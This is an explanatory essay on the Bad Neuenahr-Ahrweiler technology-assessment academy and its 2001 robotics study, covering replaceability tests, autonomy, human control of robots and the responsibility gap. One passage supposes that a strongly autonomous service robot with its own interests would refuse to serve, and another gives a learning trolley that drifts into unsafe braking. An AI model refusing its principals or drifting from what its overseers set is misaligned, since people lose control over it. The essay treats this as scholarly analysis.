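# The Europäische Akademie Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler and its 2001 study of robotics

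## What was the academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, and how did it assess technology?

The Europäische Akademie was a German institute for technology assessment in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, a town south of Bonn. Its full German name translates as European Academy for the Study of the Consequences of Scientific and Technological Developments. It started work in March 1996 under the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who directed it until 2012. Teams of scholars from different disciplines wrote joint studies there, including a 2001 book on when robots can and should take over what people do. Gethmann thought that scholars could argue rationally about whether a technology is acceptable, as well as about its effects. Most institutions in the field left the question of acceptability to politicians.

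Technology assessment (TA) is research into the likely consequences of a technology, meant to inform political and public decisions. *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025), an anthology of older German writing on the subject, traces TA to the United States Congress. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 led to an Office of Technology Assessment, set up to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. By the time the office closed in 1995, several European parliaments had taken up the idea, and the German Bundestag had had its own office, TAB, since 1990. A typical study still follows the sequence that Herbert Paschen, later the first head of the Karlsruhe institute ITAS, proposed in 1975: define the problem, gather the information, work out the consequences (including indirect and unintended ones), then derive options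 for action. The sociologist Gotthard Bechmann pointed out in 1994 that if a warning succeeds, the damage never comes, and nobody can tell whether it would have come without the warning.

The academy was a non-profit limited company owned by the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and the German Aerospace Center (DLR). According to the district yearbook, the Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler (2008), it started on 11 March 1996 and also received project money from the federal research ministry. The academy was separate from parliament and government offices, which suited Gethmann because he thought that technology assessment had often become part of the political machinery and that its scientific standing had suffered. However, the academy was not independent of all interests, since DLR itself develops technology, including robots.

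Armin Grunwald, now probably the best-known German scholar of TA, was the academy's deputy director in its early years. In an interview in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*, Grunwald and Frigo (2026), he recalls that he trained as a physicist, wrote software for airport luggage handling and studied philosophy on the side before he found his first job in TA at DLR. In 1996 he and Gethmann wrote an overview of TA concepts, which the academy published. He then edited *Rationale Technikfolgenbeurteilung* (1999), which set out the academy's approach and opened with a chapter by Gethmann. In October 1999 he moved to Karlsruhe to head ITAS, the largest TA research institute in Germany. He left before the robotics study appeared and is not among its authors. Michael Decker, who co-wrote the study, also moved to Karlsruhe later and for a time led ITAS jointly with Grunwald.

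### Acceptance and acceptability

The title of the 1999 volume means "rational technology assessment", an approach that judges a technology by whether the reasons for it stand up in argument, not by how many people accept it. In his chapter, which Grunwald and colleagues reprint in English, Gethmann begins by complaining that technology assessment (TA) institutions and moral philosophers ignored each other. The TA institutions reported what experts knew about probable consequences and left the evaluation to politics. Gethmann traces this habit to a doctrine, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, that nobody can justify a value judgement in a way that binds everyone. Moral philosophers did argue about values, but seldom in a form that a ministry or an engineer could use.

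He rejects the doctrine and holds that people can give and test reasons in a dispute about what ought to be done, much as they can in a dispute about facts. An action counts as rational when the orientation behind it "can be shown to be reasonable or justifiable for everyone". This demanding standard also applies to scientific claims, so an assessor has to examine how researchers arrived at their results and under what conditions they hold.

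Gethmann also widens what an assessor looks at by separating the result of an action from its consequences. When a company builds a factory, the result is the factory, and one consequence is that people produce things in it. Consequences include intended ones, so an assessment has to cover a technology's purpose as well as its side effects, and ask whether that purpose can be justified. He also counts procedures as techniques, from playing the violin to surgery. He says that on this definition a dog breeder makes artefacts just as a mechanical engineer does, but that this does not justify treating a dog like a machine.

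Including purposes has a practical advantage. Critics of technology ethics, Bechmann among them, argued that nobody can predict the consequences of a technology well enough to judge them morally. Grunwald answered in a 1998 essay that people usually know the purposes long before they know the side effects. For instance, they can argue about whether human spaceflight is worth doing without forecasting its consequences. When the consequences are uncertain, whether to take the risk is itself a moral question.

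Gethmann's approach depends on a distinction between acceptance and acceptability. Acceptance is whether people do in fact accept a technology, which a survey or a vote can measure. Acceptability is a norm, which a technology meets if people can reasonably be expected to accept it, given the reasons for and against. A population may welcome a technology that nobody could justify to the minority it harms, or refuse one without good reason. Gethmann wants assessments to rest on acceptability, and he thinks that only a rule-governed process of argument can establish it. He is most interested in how far society may expect particular individuals and groups to put up with something for the general good, so the distribution of risks and benefits is central to his approach.

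The assessor still needs a standard. In his work on the ethics of risk, Gethmann proposed that people should be consistent, so that someone who accepts a certain degree of risk in one area of life should accept a comparable risk elsewhere. The rule is attractive because it relies on no particular moral code. In a society whose members hold different ones, it commits each person only to the degree of risk they already accept in how they live.

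In an invented example, a town of 20,000 people is arguing about a chemical plant. Nearly everybody there drives, and driving kills 5 in every 100,000 people a year, or one person a year in the town. Engineers put the added risk from the plant at 1 in 1,000,000 per resident per year. That is one death in fifty years, a fiftieth of the risk from driving. A driver who calls the plant too dangerous to live near now has to explain why he accepts the larger risk of driving. He may have other objections, such as that the town doesn't need the plant or that the profits go elsewhere, and the rule doesn't address these. If the engineers' figure were 1 in 5,000, four times the risk of driving, his driving would not commit him to accepting the plant's risk. The argument also doesn't apply to a neighbour who never gets into a car.

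The main difficulty is the word "comparable". Suppose the plant's only risk is an explosion that has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 residents at once. The expected toll is still 0.02 deaths a year and the risk to each resident is still one in a million, yet many people would not regard this as the same sort of risk as scattered car accidents. Erwin Münch and Ortwin Renn pointed out in 1981 that people judge risks by their qualitative features as well as by expected losses. Drivers also choose to drive and have some control over what happens. Anyone who thinks such differences don't matter has to show why, because if they do matter, the rule binds people far less often than the arithmetic suggests.

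Inferring consent from behaviour is also problematic. Someone in a village without buses drives because she has no other way to get to work, and it seems a stretch to say that she has accepted the risk in a way that commits her to accepting similar risks elsewhere. The consistency rule is weak proof that people must put up with something, and it probably works best as a way of requiring people who treat similar risks differently to justify the difference.

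### The project groups

The academy assessed technology through project groups. Each group brought together experts from several disciplines, who wrote a joint study with recommendations. The Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler lists philosophy, law, economics, engineering and medicine as the usual fields, and science, politics and the public as the intended readers. Many group members came from outside the academy. The academy also ran conferences, expert meetings and colloquia.

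The topic determined which disciplines were represented in a group. A group on a medical technique needed physicians and lawyers, while one on an industrial technology could perhaps do without the physicians. Each member began by drafting a "seed text" that set out the problem from the standpoint of his or her own field, and the others then criticised it. The group also had to agree on definitions early on. An engineer who calls a machine autonomous and a philosopher who calls a person autonomous mean different things, and a study that switches between the two meanings can seem to prove more than it has. Gethmann argues in his chapter that experts from different fields cannot understand one another until they have examined the language each field uses, so assessors should first reconstruct the core concepts of the debate.

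From there the group worked towards a common argument, aiming for a single text for which all the members would take joint responsibility. Outside experts reviewed the work before it was final, and the recommendations came at the end, drawn from the argument. This fits the theory that a good reason is one that holds for everybody, because a lawyer's claim that has held up under questioning by an engineer and an economist has passed at least a small test of whether others can accept it.

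Gethmann wanted such work done as early as possible in the life of a technology, while society can still steer it cheaply, because late corrections to large projects are expensive and leave what he calls "investment ruins" behind. But work done that early is far removed from any particular decision. He describes the approach as "practice-oriented, but not directly implementation-oriented", and a member of parliament who has to vote on a bill next month would get more help from a TAB report.

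### The case for participation

The main objection to the project groups was that all their members were experts. Disputes over technology are partly disputes over how people want to live together, but the scholars who settled them in a project group were unelected, and the people who would bear the consequences had no part in the discussion. The objection was older than the academy. In 1975 Paschen had called for as much active, direct participation as possible, including by groups with little economic power. In 1992 Bechmann rejected what he called the elitist model of policy advice, in which a chief scientist or an academy of science issues an authoritative evaluation. He also doubted that arguments persuade politicians much, because they tend to accept findings that match their existing goals and can dismiss the rest as subjective.

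Fritz Gloede, another Karlsruhe researcher, noticed in 1994 that people defended participation for different reasons. Some thought that citizens and interest groups had knowledge needed for a good decision. Others regarded a say in technology policy as a democratic right, and still others hoped that opponents would learn from one another. The distinction matters for the academy because a group of experts can gather more knowledge by hearing more witnesses, but it cannot satisfy a claim to a democratic say by reasoning more carefully.

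Grunwald replies in his 1998 essay that acceptance does not show a decision to be right. Politicians need to know which values people hold, or their programmes will fail. But the fact that a population holds a value does not make it legitimate, and to assume that it does is to infer what ought to be from what is. Critics such as the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and his followers held that a society with many moralities has no use for ethics, since no principle binds everybody. Grunwald answers that ethics is needed only where moralities conflict, because people who all shared one morality would have nothing to argue about.

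Experience with participatory assessment also lent the academy some support. From 1991 to 1993 the Berlin Social Science Center ran a large participatory assessment of genetically engineered herbicide-resistant crops. The groups critical of genetic engineering walked out, and industry went ahead with releases while the talks were still under way. Gloede attributed the failure to the clashing expectations of industry, critics and organisers. Leonhard Hennen favoured public discourse but, drawing on the same case, thought such procedures highly unlikely to produce consensus on very controversial issues.

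Grunwald's reply is a good argument against the view that a poll or a citizens' conference can establish what is right, but a much weaker argument that a panel of professors can. By Gethmann's own standard, reasons must be justifiable for everyone, including the people affected, and a panel that never meets those people has to guess what they would say. Gethmann seems to have seen some of this himself. According to Grunwald and colleagues, he concedes in the end that the two approaches complement each other and that dialogue between them matters more than drawing a boundary. The same editors observe that TA studies now often include applied ethics in just the way he proposed, in robotics among other fields. Participation has spread at least as far, since Grunwald says in the interview with him and Frigo that it has made its way into all areas of TA.

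### The academy after Gethmann

The academy moved towards participation after Gethmann left. On 27 March 2013 its two owners appointed Petra Ahrweiler, a sociologist who worked on innovation networks and computer simulations of social systems (Europäische Akademie, *Petra Ahrweiler new Director of European Academy Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler GmbH*, 2013). In June 2014 the institute took an English name, EA European Academy of Technology and Innovation Assessment. Ahrweiler's reasons were that it now also studied innovation and worked with partners from all over the world (EA European Academy, 2014). In its new laboratory, the EA Lab, researchers used agent-based models (simulations in which many actors respond to one another) to test competing strategies before anyone adopted them.

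Ahrweiler described the laboratory as a place where many groups in society could contribute their expertise, in the press release for the institute's anniversary, EA European Academy's *20 Jahre Forschung zu Technikfolgenabschätzung und Innovation* (2016). Gethmann's project groups had no such partners, but from March 2015 researchers on a project called EnAHRgie worked with local politicians, officials, businesses and civil society groups on a plan for the Ahrweiler district to meet its energy needs entirely from renewable sources by 2030. They had to deal with conflicts over land between wind and solar power on one side and farming, vineyards, tourism and housing on the other, and they wrote a guide to involving citizens in the decisions.

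In December 2017, when the institute presented the district plan in EA European Academy's *Die Energiewende ist machbar* (2017), its letterhead listed Stefan Latussek as managing director, and it still described itself as an institution of the state and DLR. It almost certainly continues as the Institut für qualifizierende Innovationsforschung und -beratung (IQIB), an institute for innovation research and consulting in the same town. idw's *IQIB*, the German science press service's page for the newer institute, lists releases from 2012 to 2017, and their dates match the academy's announcements of Ahrweiler's appointment and of the new name in 2014.

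The ownership has also changed. Rhineland-Palatinate listed the academy among its direct holdings in its *Beteiligungsbericht 2015* (2015), but neither the academy nor IQIB appears in the corresponding list in its *Beteiligungsbericht 2019* (2019), so the state had probably withdrawn by then. DLR's *ZKI Supports IQIB Opening Ceremony* (2025) confirms that IQIB is a DLR subsidiary. In September 2025, IQIB opened new premises in the town's historic thermal baths, under its managing director Roman Noetzel. Its work now includes training for smart-city managers and a project on AI-supported systems for crisis management, according to DKKV, a German association for disaster preparedness that attended the opening. After an earlier visit, DKKV listed technology assessment, innovation dynamics and systems analysis among IQIB's research fields.

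## How did the robotics study decide whether a robot can replace a person?

The robotics study goes back to Michael Decker, who published a paper in the academy's series, the Graue Reihe, in 1997 on whether human beings are replaceable. In a chapter from 2000 he applied the question to an imagined hospital. A robot about a metre and a half tall greets visitors at the entrance and takes them where they want to go. Other robots bring meals and feed patients, and wheelchairs drive themselves to the examination rooms. Doctors use a software system to check their diagnoses. In the operating theatre robots drill, cut and sew while the surgeon steers them with a joystick, and in intensive care they monitor patients and suggest treatments. Some of these machines take over a person's work, but the surgeon at the joystick still operates and the doctor who consults the software still makes a diagnosis.

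The academy gave the question to a project group of eight, who worked on it for two years under the title "Robotik. Optionen der Ersetzbarkeit des Menschen" (options for replacing human beings). Christaller, Decker, Gilsbach and colleagues (2001) published the result as *Robotik*, with a milder subtitle about prospects for human action in the society of the future.

Three of the eight members came from robotics and artificial intelligence. Thomas Christaller worked on AI, Gerhard Schweitzer taught robotics at ETH Zurich, and Gerd Hirzinger headed the robotics institute of DLR, which co-owned the academy. Joachim Gilsbach was a neurosurgeon, Dieter Sturma a philosopher, and Karl Lauterbach a health economist who later became Germany's health minister. Erich Schweighofer specialized in legal informatics and international law in Vienna, and Decker worked in technology assessment. Nobody in the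 group came from nursing, although it made recommendations about care robots.

The book has seven chapters: an introduction, rational technology assessment and robotics, the technology and its visions, robotics and human action, law, the health economics of robotics and telematics, and a summary with recommendations. It has no chapter on the economics of factory work, which earlier studies had covered.

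German-speaking researchers had been assessing industrial robots since the 1970s, and a 1982 conference in Linz discussed what such robots meant for business and society. The researchers studied how robots changed factory work, whether they paid for themselves and how they affected the labour market. In 2001 the new subjects were service robots, which leave the factory and work among people with no training in handling them, and machines that control much of their own behaviour. At about that time, Burgard, Christaller and Knoll wrote in a handbook chapter, also called *Robotik*, that the world had just under a million industrial robots, while many service robots were only then leaving the experimental stage. According to the preface to the 2001 study, reprinted in Decker and Christaller's *Robotik* (2014), a wider public debate had begun in Germany only in the middle of the previous year.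 It took place in the arts pages of the newspapers and had more to do with personal visions than with scientific facts.

### What counts as a robot

The group defined robots as sensorimotor machines for extending the human capacity to act. *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern?* (Decker 2017) quotes the passage in full. A robot consists of mechatronic components (mechanics and electronics designed as one system), sensors and computer-based controls. It has more degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) than other machines, and a larger and more varied range of behaviour.

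Under this definition, the diagnostic software in Decker's hospital is not a robot because it has no body. The joystick-driven surgical machine is a robot, because the definition doesn't require a robot to act on its own. The definition also sets no threshold, so a robot differs from an elaborate washing machine in degree. An older definition from the Association of German Engineers requires a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three independent axes, which fits a welding arm better than a machine that guides visitors around a hospital.

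The phrase about extending the human capacity to act has larger consequences because it makes a person's purpose part of the definition. In *Roboterethik*, an introduction to robot ethics, Janina Loh (2019) defines a robot without mentioning a purpose, as an electro-mechanical machine with its own body, at least one processor, sensors, and effectors that turn signals into movement. It can act physically on its surroundings, and its behaviour is autonomous or at least looks it. Loh's definition excludes remote-controlled drones, which the academy's group could have counted as robots.

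### The four tests

Decker sees robots as means to human ends. *Caregiving robots and ethical reflection* (Decker 2008) describes them as taking over human actions or parts of actions. A night nurse, for example, lifts patients, hands out medicine, notices when somebody is frightened and decides when to call a doctor. A robot could take over the lifting without coming close to replacing the nurse. So an assessor has to examine replaceability (Ersetzbarkeit) action by action, in technical, economic, legal and ethical terms.

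Decker's technical example is the vacuum cleaner. A robot can replace a person if it achieves the purpose of the action, a clean floor, even if it moves differently from a person. The answer therefore depends on how one describes the purpose. If the job includes the stairs and the space under the chairs, a robot that only circles the living room does only part of it. Buyers seem to accept this partial replacement, since manufacturers sold 23.2 million private and household robots in 2019, including vacuum cleaners, according to industry figures in Decker (2022), *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen?*.

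For the economic test he uses the exhibition hall in Leipzig, which has 10,000 square metres of glass to clean. At invented prices, a crew that charges €2 per square metre and comes four times a year would cost €80,000 a year. A purpose-built robot that costs €300,000, lasts ten years and needs €25,000 a year for operation and repairs would cost €55,000 a year, saving the hall €25,000. A shop with 100 square metres of glass would pay its window cleaner only €800 a year at the same rate, so it would never buy the robot. Whether the robot passes the economic test therefore depends on the building, even when the task is the same. The calculation also leaves out the effect on the cleaners, whose lost wages account for most of the saving.

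The legal example is a service robot that learns. Its behaviour changes through use, so its maker does not determine all of it in advance, and someone has to decide who is responsible for damage that neither maker nor owner foresaw. A technically excellent and profitable robot may fail on this question. The ethical example is the care robot, and the group needed principles to judge it.

### Two ethical principles

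The ban on instrumentalisation (Instrumentalisierungsverbot) comes from Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. A patient may use a nurse as a means to getting well, but may not treat her as if she had no ends of her own. In robotics, the group tied the ban to the competence to set ends (Zwecksetzungskompetenz), the authority to decide what an action is for, which they reserved for persons. A hospital would violate the ban if it made patients wake, wash and eat to suit a robot's schedule, even if they were clean, well fed and cheaper to look after.

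The other principle is fair distribution. Decker notes that robots create winners and losers, which raises questions of justice even where the overall effect looks harmless. Most economists in the debate he reviews expect the labour market to gain about as many tasks as it loses, but whole occupations may still disappear, and people who have to retrain may end up in worse-paid work. In care, the principle would also apply to patients. It could be unfair for the rich to have nurses and the poor to have machines, even if the machines were good enough that nobody was treated merely as a means.

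In his 2008 article, Decker says that technology assessment combines two kinds of ethics, one that starts from general principles and one that weighs consequences and benefits. The ban belongs to the first kind, so an assessor can apply it to a prototype. To judge a distribution, the assessor has to know who will gain and lose, which means waiting for evidence or making a forecast. If the ban is absolute, no saving can outweigh a breach of it, so the four tests can't be combined into a single score.

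### A care robot under all four tests

By 2008, engineers had built Care-O-bot, a household assistant, and RI-MAN, a Japanese robot designed to lift people, so a care robot was technically plausible. But a nursing home is much harder for a robot than a factory or an operating theatre, which people can arrange around the machine. Decker points out that homes and hospitals are far from standardised, and care combines physical tasks with kindness and company. He concludes that robots cannot provide comprehensive care alone and that the realistic model is cooperation between robots and people. *Service Robotics and Human Labor* (Decker, Fischer and Ott, 2017) also considers cooperation alongside substitution.

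The economics differ from those of the Leipzig glass because carers are scarce. Decker's 2008 article cites estimates that Germany lacked 40,000 carers and the world more than 4 million doctors, nurses, midwives and other health workers. Without a robot, many patients may wait a long time for care or get none, so a robot could be worth having even if it costs more than a nurse's wage.

Care is a legally regulated profession. Decker cites a 1977 European directive that coordinates national rules on the work of nurses responsible for general care. A robot that takes over part of a nurse's work therefore enters a field where there are already legal rules about who does what, and it also raises the question of liability.

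The group held on ethical grounds that only humans can responsibly care for other humans, and that replacing a patient's human carers with robots would treat the patient as an object. It accepted robots as tools and technical assistants for tasks such as fetching and lifting, including in people's homes, where they can help people stay independent.

This seems right, but it is hard to separate a task from the care around it. Nursing scholars reviewed by Decker describe good care as work done through interaction, which depends on understanding the individual case. On that view, feeding a patient is also a chance to notice that she has stopped eating. A robot could take over every task, each for good reasons and without breaking the rule, and still leave her with hardly any human contact. The verdict also offers little to a patient for whom no carer is available, since giving her an imperfect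 machine may show her more respect than leaving her alone.

The tests also begin with a robot and look for an action it could take over, so nobody has to show that the action was the problem. Decker came to see this as a serious weakness of care robotics. He wrote in 2022 that funders often call for a robot from the outset, and that once a project has promised a robotic arm for a nursing bed, users can suggest changes to the arm but can hardly propose something other than a robot. In an earlier project on people with dementia, which Decker presented in 2017, he and his colleagues reversed the order. They silently observed life in a care home for ten days, interviewed residents and managers, and held group discussions with carers, relatives and volunteers before experts developed any technical options.

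### Three levels of autonomy

The group kept the engineer's sense of "autonomous" apart from the philosopher's and added an ideal one.

| Level | Who or what has it | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Technical autonomy | Machines | Controlling movements and actions within a given range |
| Personal autonomy | Persons | Spontaneously adopting attitudes and acting for reasons, in ways that are in principle unpredictable |
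| Ideal autonomy | Persons under ideal conditions | Acting from moral self-determination alone, so that everyone's actions fit together |

The group regarded personal autonomy as autonomy proper. It need not be moral, or even especially rational. The group's typical case was a life plan, made up of what it called second-order wishes and interests. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette may also wish she didn't, and arrange her life accordingly. Ideal autonomy describes a world that doesn't exist. The group's models for it were Rousseau's social contract and Kant's kingdom of ends, a community in which all treat one another as ends.

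A machine that gains technical autonomy controls more of its own movements in more situations, but it does not acquire wishes about its wishes or reasons for what it does. Decker later made the same point by contrasting strong and weak autonomy. If someone takes a lifebelt from a yacht, a court will judge him differently depending on whether he threw it to a drowning man or sold it at a flea market. We expect a person to have such a reason and to be able to give it. A weakly autonomous system follows rules that others have given it, and works out the best response from its data and preset preferences. Decker says that such a system calculates rather than chooses, so we shouldn't say that it decides. The usage he objected to has nevertheless become common. A year later, the German engineering academy acatech wrote in *Robots, artificial intelligence and humans* (2023), while reporting on a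 talk of his, that robots "are now also able to take decisions".

The argument succeeds in showing that a machine is not a person just because it is called "autonomous". A self-driving car, for example, is not a person just because it drives itself. But the argument does not prove that no machine could ever have personal autonomy. That would need a separate argument about what acting for reasons requires.

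### Does unpredictability separate persons from machines?

The weakest part of the definition is unpredictability. Decker himself gave a problematic example, AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers trained it on 30 million human moves and then had it play thousands of games against itself. It later made winning moves that professionals first took for mistakes. Decker describes these moves as outside the experts' "interval of expected actions". He asks in which applications society should tolerate such surprises, and suggests that in some of them a robot might learn only in the laboratory, or store what it learns until a technician has checked it.

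Defenders of the definition can point to the words "in principle". Someone with the program, its data and enough time could recompute each of AlphaGo's moves. No one can do this for a person, but that may only reflect how little anyone knows about brains. The British brain researcher Donald MacKay, whose 1967 book Decker lists among his references in 2008, offered a better argument. Suppose a scientist predicts a woman's choice perfectly and tells her. Hearing the prediction changes her brain, so the prediction no longer describes the state from which she chooses, and she is not bound to believe it. But much the same argument would apply to a machine that took in predictions about itself and adjusted its behaviour.

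Unpredictability is not a good sign of autonomy. A woman who always keeps her promises is far more predictable than a roulette wheel, yet only she acts for reasons. The group's distinction has to rest on acting for reasons, and it would probably be stronger without the clause about prediction.

Decker also treats inventiveness as a mark of strong autonomy. His example is a person who opens a beer bottle with a folding ruler. In 2022 he wrote that autonomous technology is not inventive and works only within a given frame. AlphaGo had already made this doubtful by inventing moves in Go. One can reply that AlphaGo did not choose to play Go, but then the difference between people and machines lies in who sets the goal, and no longer in how inventively they pursue it.

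### Are robots only tools?

The conclusion that robots are means to human ends follows rather too easily if a robot is defined as something that extends the human capacity to act. A machine with purposes of its own would not count as a robot under the group's definition, but people would still have to decide how to treat it.

Decker has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the definition. He says strong autonomy in machines is undesirable because a service robot with interests of its own would sooner or later refuse to serve. That is a good reason not to build such a robot, but it doesn't settle what people would owe it if somebody built it anyway.

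Others have argued that robots can be moral agents, meaning that their actions can be judged morally. Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006) argues that a robot can be one without being a person if it meets three conditions. It must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, its behaviour must make sense only if one ascribes to it an intention to do good or harm, and it must behave as if it understood a responsibility to others. Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006) proposes a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might gradually move. Decker discusses the position of the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who thinks that a robot has a limited form of moral agency if it runs software that represents beliefs, desires and intentions, because it then behaves as if it acted for reasons.

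A separate claim is that robots are moral patients, beings that others can treat well or badly. Loh argues that even if robots cannot act morally, they should have a place in the moral universe, as animals, plants and landscapes do. Their value may be only instrumental, so accepting this view does not require accepting robot rights. Loh also discusses more radical "inclusive" approaches, whose supporters reject the sharp division between moral subjects and objects and locate agency in the relations between humans and other beings.

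Part of this is compatible with the study's position. People could have a duty not to abuse a robot because cruelty to a lifelike machine coarsens the person who practises it or distresses people attached to it. That duty would be owed to persons, and the ban on instrumentalisation would stay as it is. Decker mentions the regret that viewers of the film *Ich bin dein Mensch* may feel when a humanoid robot is about to lose its memory, but says that the moral standing of robots would need a separate discussion.

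The 2001 study group would resist the idea that robots can be agents, and their best argument concerns responsibility. Loh's minimal conditions for responsibility are the ability to communicate, autonomy and judgement. Bareis, in a 2020 review of *Roboterethik*, objects that if these conditions are read functionally, ordinary algorithms meet all three, because they turn inputs into outputs, have some latitude in their calculations and score their own results. If that were enough, a manufacturer could blame the robot whenever something went wrong. Bareis also asks whether one can remove the moral difference between humans and robots without weakening human responsibility. The inclusive approaches face the same difficulty, since they assign responsibility to a whole network and each member can easily disown it.

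But treating robots as tools doesn't by itself keep humans responsible. Decker takes an example from the roboticist Jochen Steil, in which software reads X-rays better than doctors do while the doctor remains formally in charge. Anyone who disagrees with the software now has to justify it, although nobody decided to shift the burden of proof. This reduces the doctor's authority even though the software is clearly a tool.

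The group's distinction also lacks a test, since it defines personal autonomy without saying how an observer could tell that a machine had acquired it. The expectation that persons can explain themselves used to help answer this, but it helps less now that language models give reasons on request. Misselhorn's functional criterion can at least be applied, though it may be too broad. The group could answer that a reason must matter to the one who acts on it, and that nothing matters to a machine. Many people would agree, but this is a claim about minds that the four tests cannot settle.

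## What did the study recommend, and how have its recommendations held up?

The study's sixteen recommendations covered, among other things, which robots to promote, how people should control them, what to do about machines that learn, who should have to prove what after an accident, and how much robots should do in surgery and care. European legislators have since dealt with several of the same problems, but there is no sign that they drew on the book, even where the law resembles a recommendation.

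### Expansion robots

The first recommendation was to promote "expansion robots" (Expansionsroboter). The term fits the group's definition of a robot as a machine that extends the human capacity to act. It probably means robots that let people do things they otherwise couldn't do, or could do only at great risk. Decker (2022) gives two examples in *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, a set of slides for a talk to safety specialists in Wuppertal. One is a machine from Meyco, a Swiss maker of equipment for spraying concrete onto tunnel walls. The machine lets the operator stand back from freshly cut rock. The other example, to which Decker added a question mark, is RI-MAN, the Japanese robot for lifting people.

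The question mark seems justified. RI-MAN extends what a nurse can do if she can't lift a heavy patient alone, but it replaces a nurse if two of them used to lift the patient together. Whether a robot counts as an expansion robot therefore depends on how an employer uses it, which makes the recommendation hard to apply to a prototype.

Buyers have not obviously favoured expansion. *Service robotics* (Decker, Dillmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that manufacturers had sold 77,000 service robots for commercial use by the end of 2010, 30 per cent of them for defence, rescue and security and 25 per cent for agriculture. A bomb-disposal robot is a clear case of expansion, but a milking robot mostly does what a farmer used to do.

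### Control and consent

Decker has repeated the second recommendation most often. *ITA-Monitoring „Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements“* (Krings, Böhle and colleagues, 2012), a short study from ITAS, quotes it in full. Persons keep the competence to set ends, and designers have to respect the ban on instrumentalisation when they decide who can overrule whom. People can take responsibility for a robot only if they can control it, so they must be able to see what it is doing, predict it and influence it. If a robotic bed begins to turn a patient and the nurse doesn't know why, had no reason to expect it and can't stop it, the nurse can't take responsibility for the result.

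The group added a rule about consent. Whenever a robot has room to make its own decisions, the people affected should learn of this and agree to it, expressly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care, a refusal should work as a veto. (The group wrote here of a robot's "own" latitude for decisions, although Decker later argued that machines only calculate.)

The veto is the boldest part of the recommendation and the hardest to apply. Krings and colleagues note the objection that some patients are cognitively impaired. This is true of many of the people care robots are designed for, since about 1.2 million people in Germany had dementia, according to figures Decker presented in 2017. He also said that people with dementia want to live independently and feel patronised, their relatives want the best therapy with as much safety as possible, and professional carers want good therapy but are short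 of time. A daughter who exercises the veto for her father may therefore well choose a safer option that he would have refused.

Consent is also impractical in public places. A cyclist on a farm track may meet a driverless tractor without anyone having asked for his consent. He could be said to have given "tacit" consent, but only if merely being there counts as consent.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar idea of control. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices with AI, must design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard their output and stop them. Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December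 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Unlike the study, the Act puts the overseer in charge of stopping the machine. In a hospital the overseer would be a member of staff, and the Act gives the patient no veto. Patients have to rely on German medical law, which requires doctors to get consent before treating anyone. That protects a patient from an unwanted operation, but it is less clear that it would let a nursing-home resident keep a robot out of her room.

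Being able to stop the machine may also not be enough. A car that switches itself off at 120 km/h, for example, has not given its driver control. A German expert forum on autonomous systems, which Decker quotes, concluded in 2017 that an emergency stop is not enough when something goes wrong, and that the system must hand over control in an orderly, transparent way that suits the situation.

Other advisers have come to similar views about who should decide. In the same year, Decker reports, an ethics commission told the German transport ministry that cars should not be allowed to weigh some people's lives against others' in an unavoidable accident. In its brochure on social robots, the Swiss technology assessment foundation TA-SWISS prioritises transparency and leaves the final decision to humans.

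### Learning robots and the black box

Learning makes a robot less predictable, which is hard to reconcile with the second recommendation. The group recommended separating learning robots from other robots, making their learning visible to the user and recording it in a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder.

A ban would have ruled out most robots for the home. Every flat is different, and Decker and colleagues point out that a layperson will not spend long programming a machine, so the robot has to do most of the adapting. Older users and people in need of care may be unable to instruct it properly, or may overestimate what it can do. Researchers in Karlsruhe therefore wanted their kitchen robot ARMAR to learn from demonstration. But the user then becomes a teacher, possibly without knowing it. If she can see that the robot is learning, she can at least correct it or avoid teaching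 it a bad habit.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Changes that a system learns after sale don't count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, if the provider specified them in advance and had them assessed. Since 2017, Germany has required highly automated cars to record when and where control passes between driver and system. None of these rules expressly requires a record of what a machine has learnt and from which experiences, so the study's recommendation goes further than current law.

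The study's version has two drawbacks. One is the risk to privacy, because a robot that records what it learns in a bedroom also records the person who sleeps there. idw's *Roboter* (2012) reports that the lawyer Eric Hilgendorf warned of this at a public discussion on robots that the academy held in November 2012. He said that learning robots must collect and store countless details about their surroundings and often send them over long distances to an operator. The roboticist Jochen Steil, whom Decker quotes, calls assistive robotics two-faced because it offers both help and surveillance.

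The other drawback is that a complete record may explain very little. A recorder could store every change in a neural network's millions of connections, and an expert reading the file might still fail to work out why the robot now turns left at the door.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem of who is responsible for a learning machine's actions its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we hold makers and operators responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. If a machine changes its own behaviour through use, they can no longer predict it, and blaming them would be unfair. In his view, society then has to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

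Suppose a nursing home buys a robotic trolley that learns to deliver meals faster. The carers step aside whenever they see it coming, so over six months it learns to brake later. One morning a resident with a walking frame doesn't step aside, and the trolley hits her and breaks her hip. The trolley braked in time when the maker delivered it, the home followed the manual, and the carers had stepped aside out of politeness.

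A black box would help the investigators a good deal by showing when the trolley began to brake later and which encounters led to the change. They might also discover that the maker had received warnings from other homes, or that the manager had switched off a speed limit. The apparent gap would then turn out to be ordinary negligence. But the record might also confirm that everyone had acted carefully, in which case the gap would remain.

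I think Matthias moves too quickly from unpredictable behaviour to blameless makers, however.

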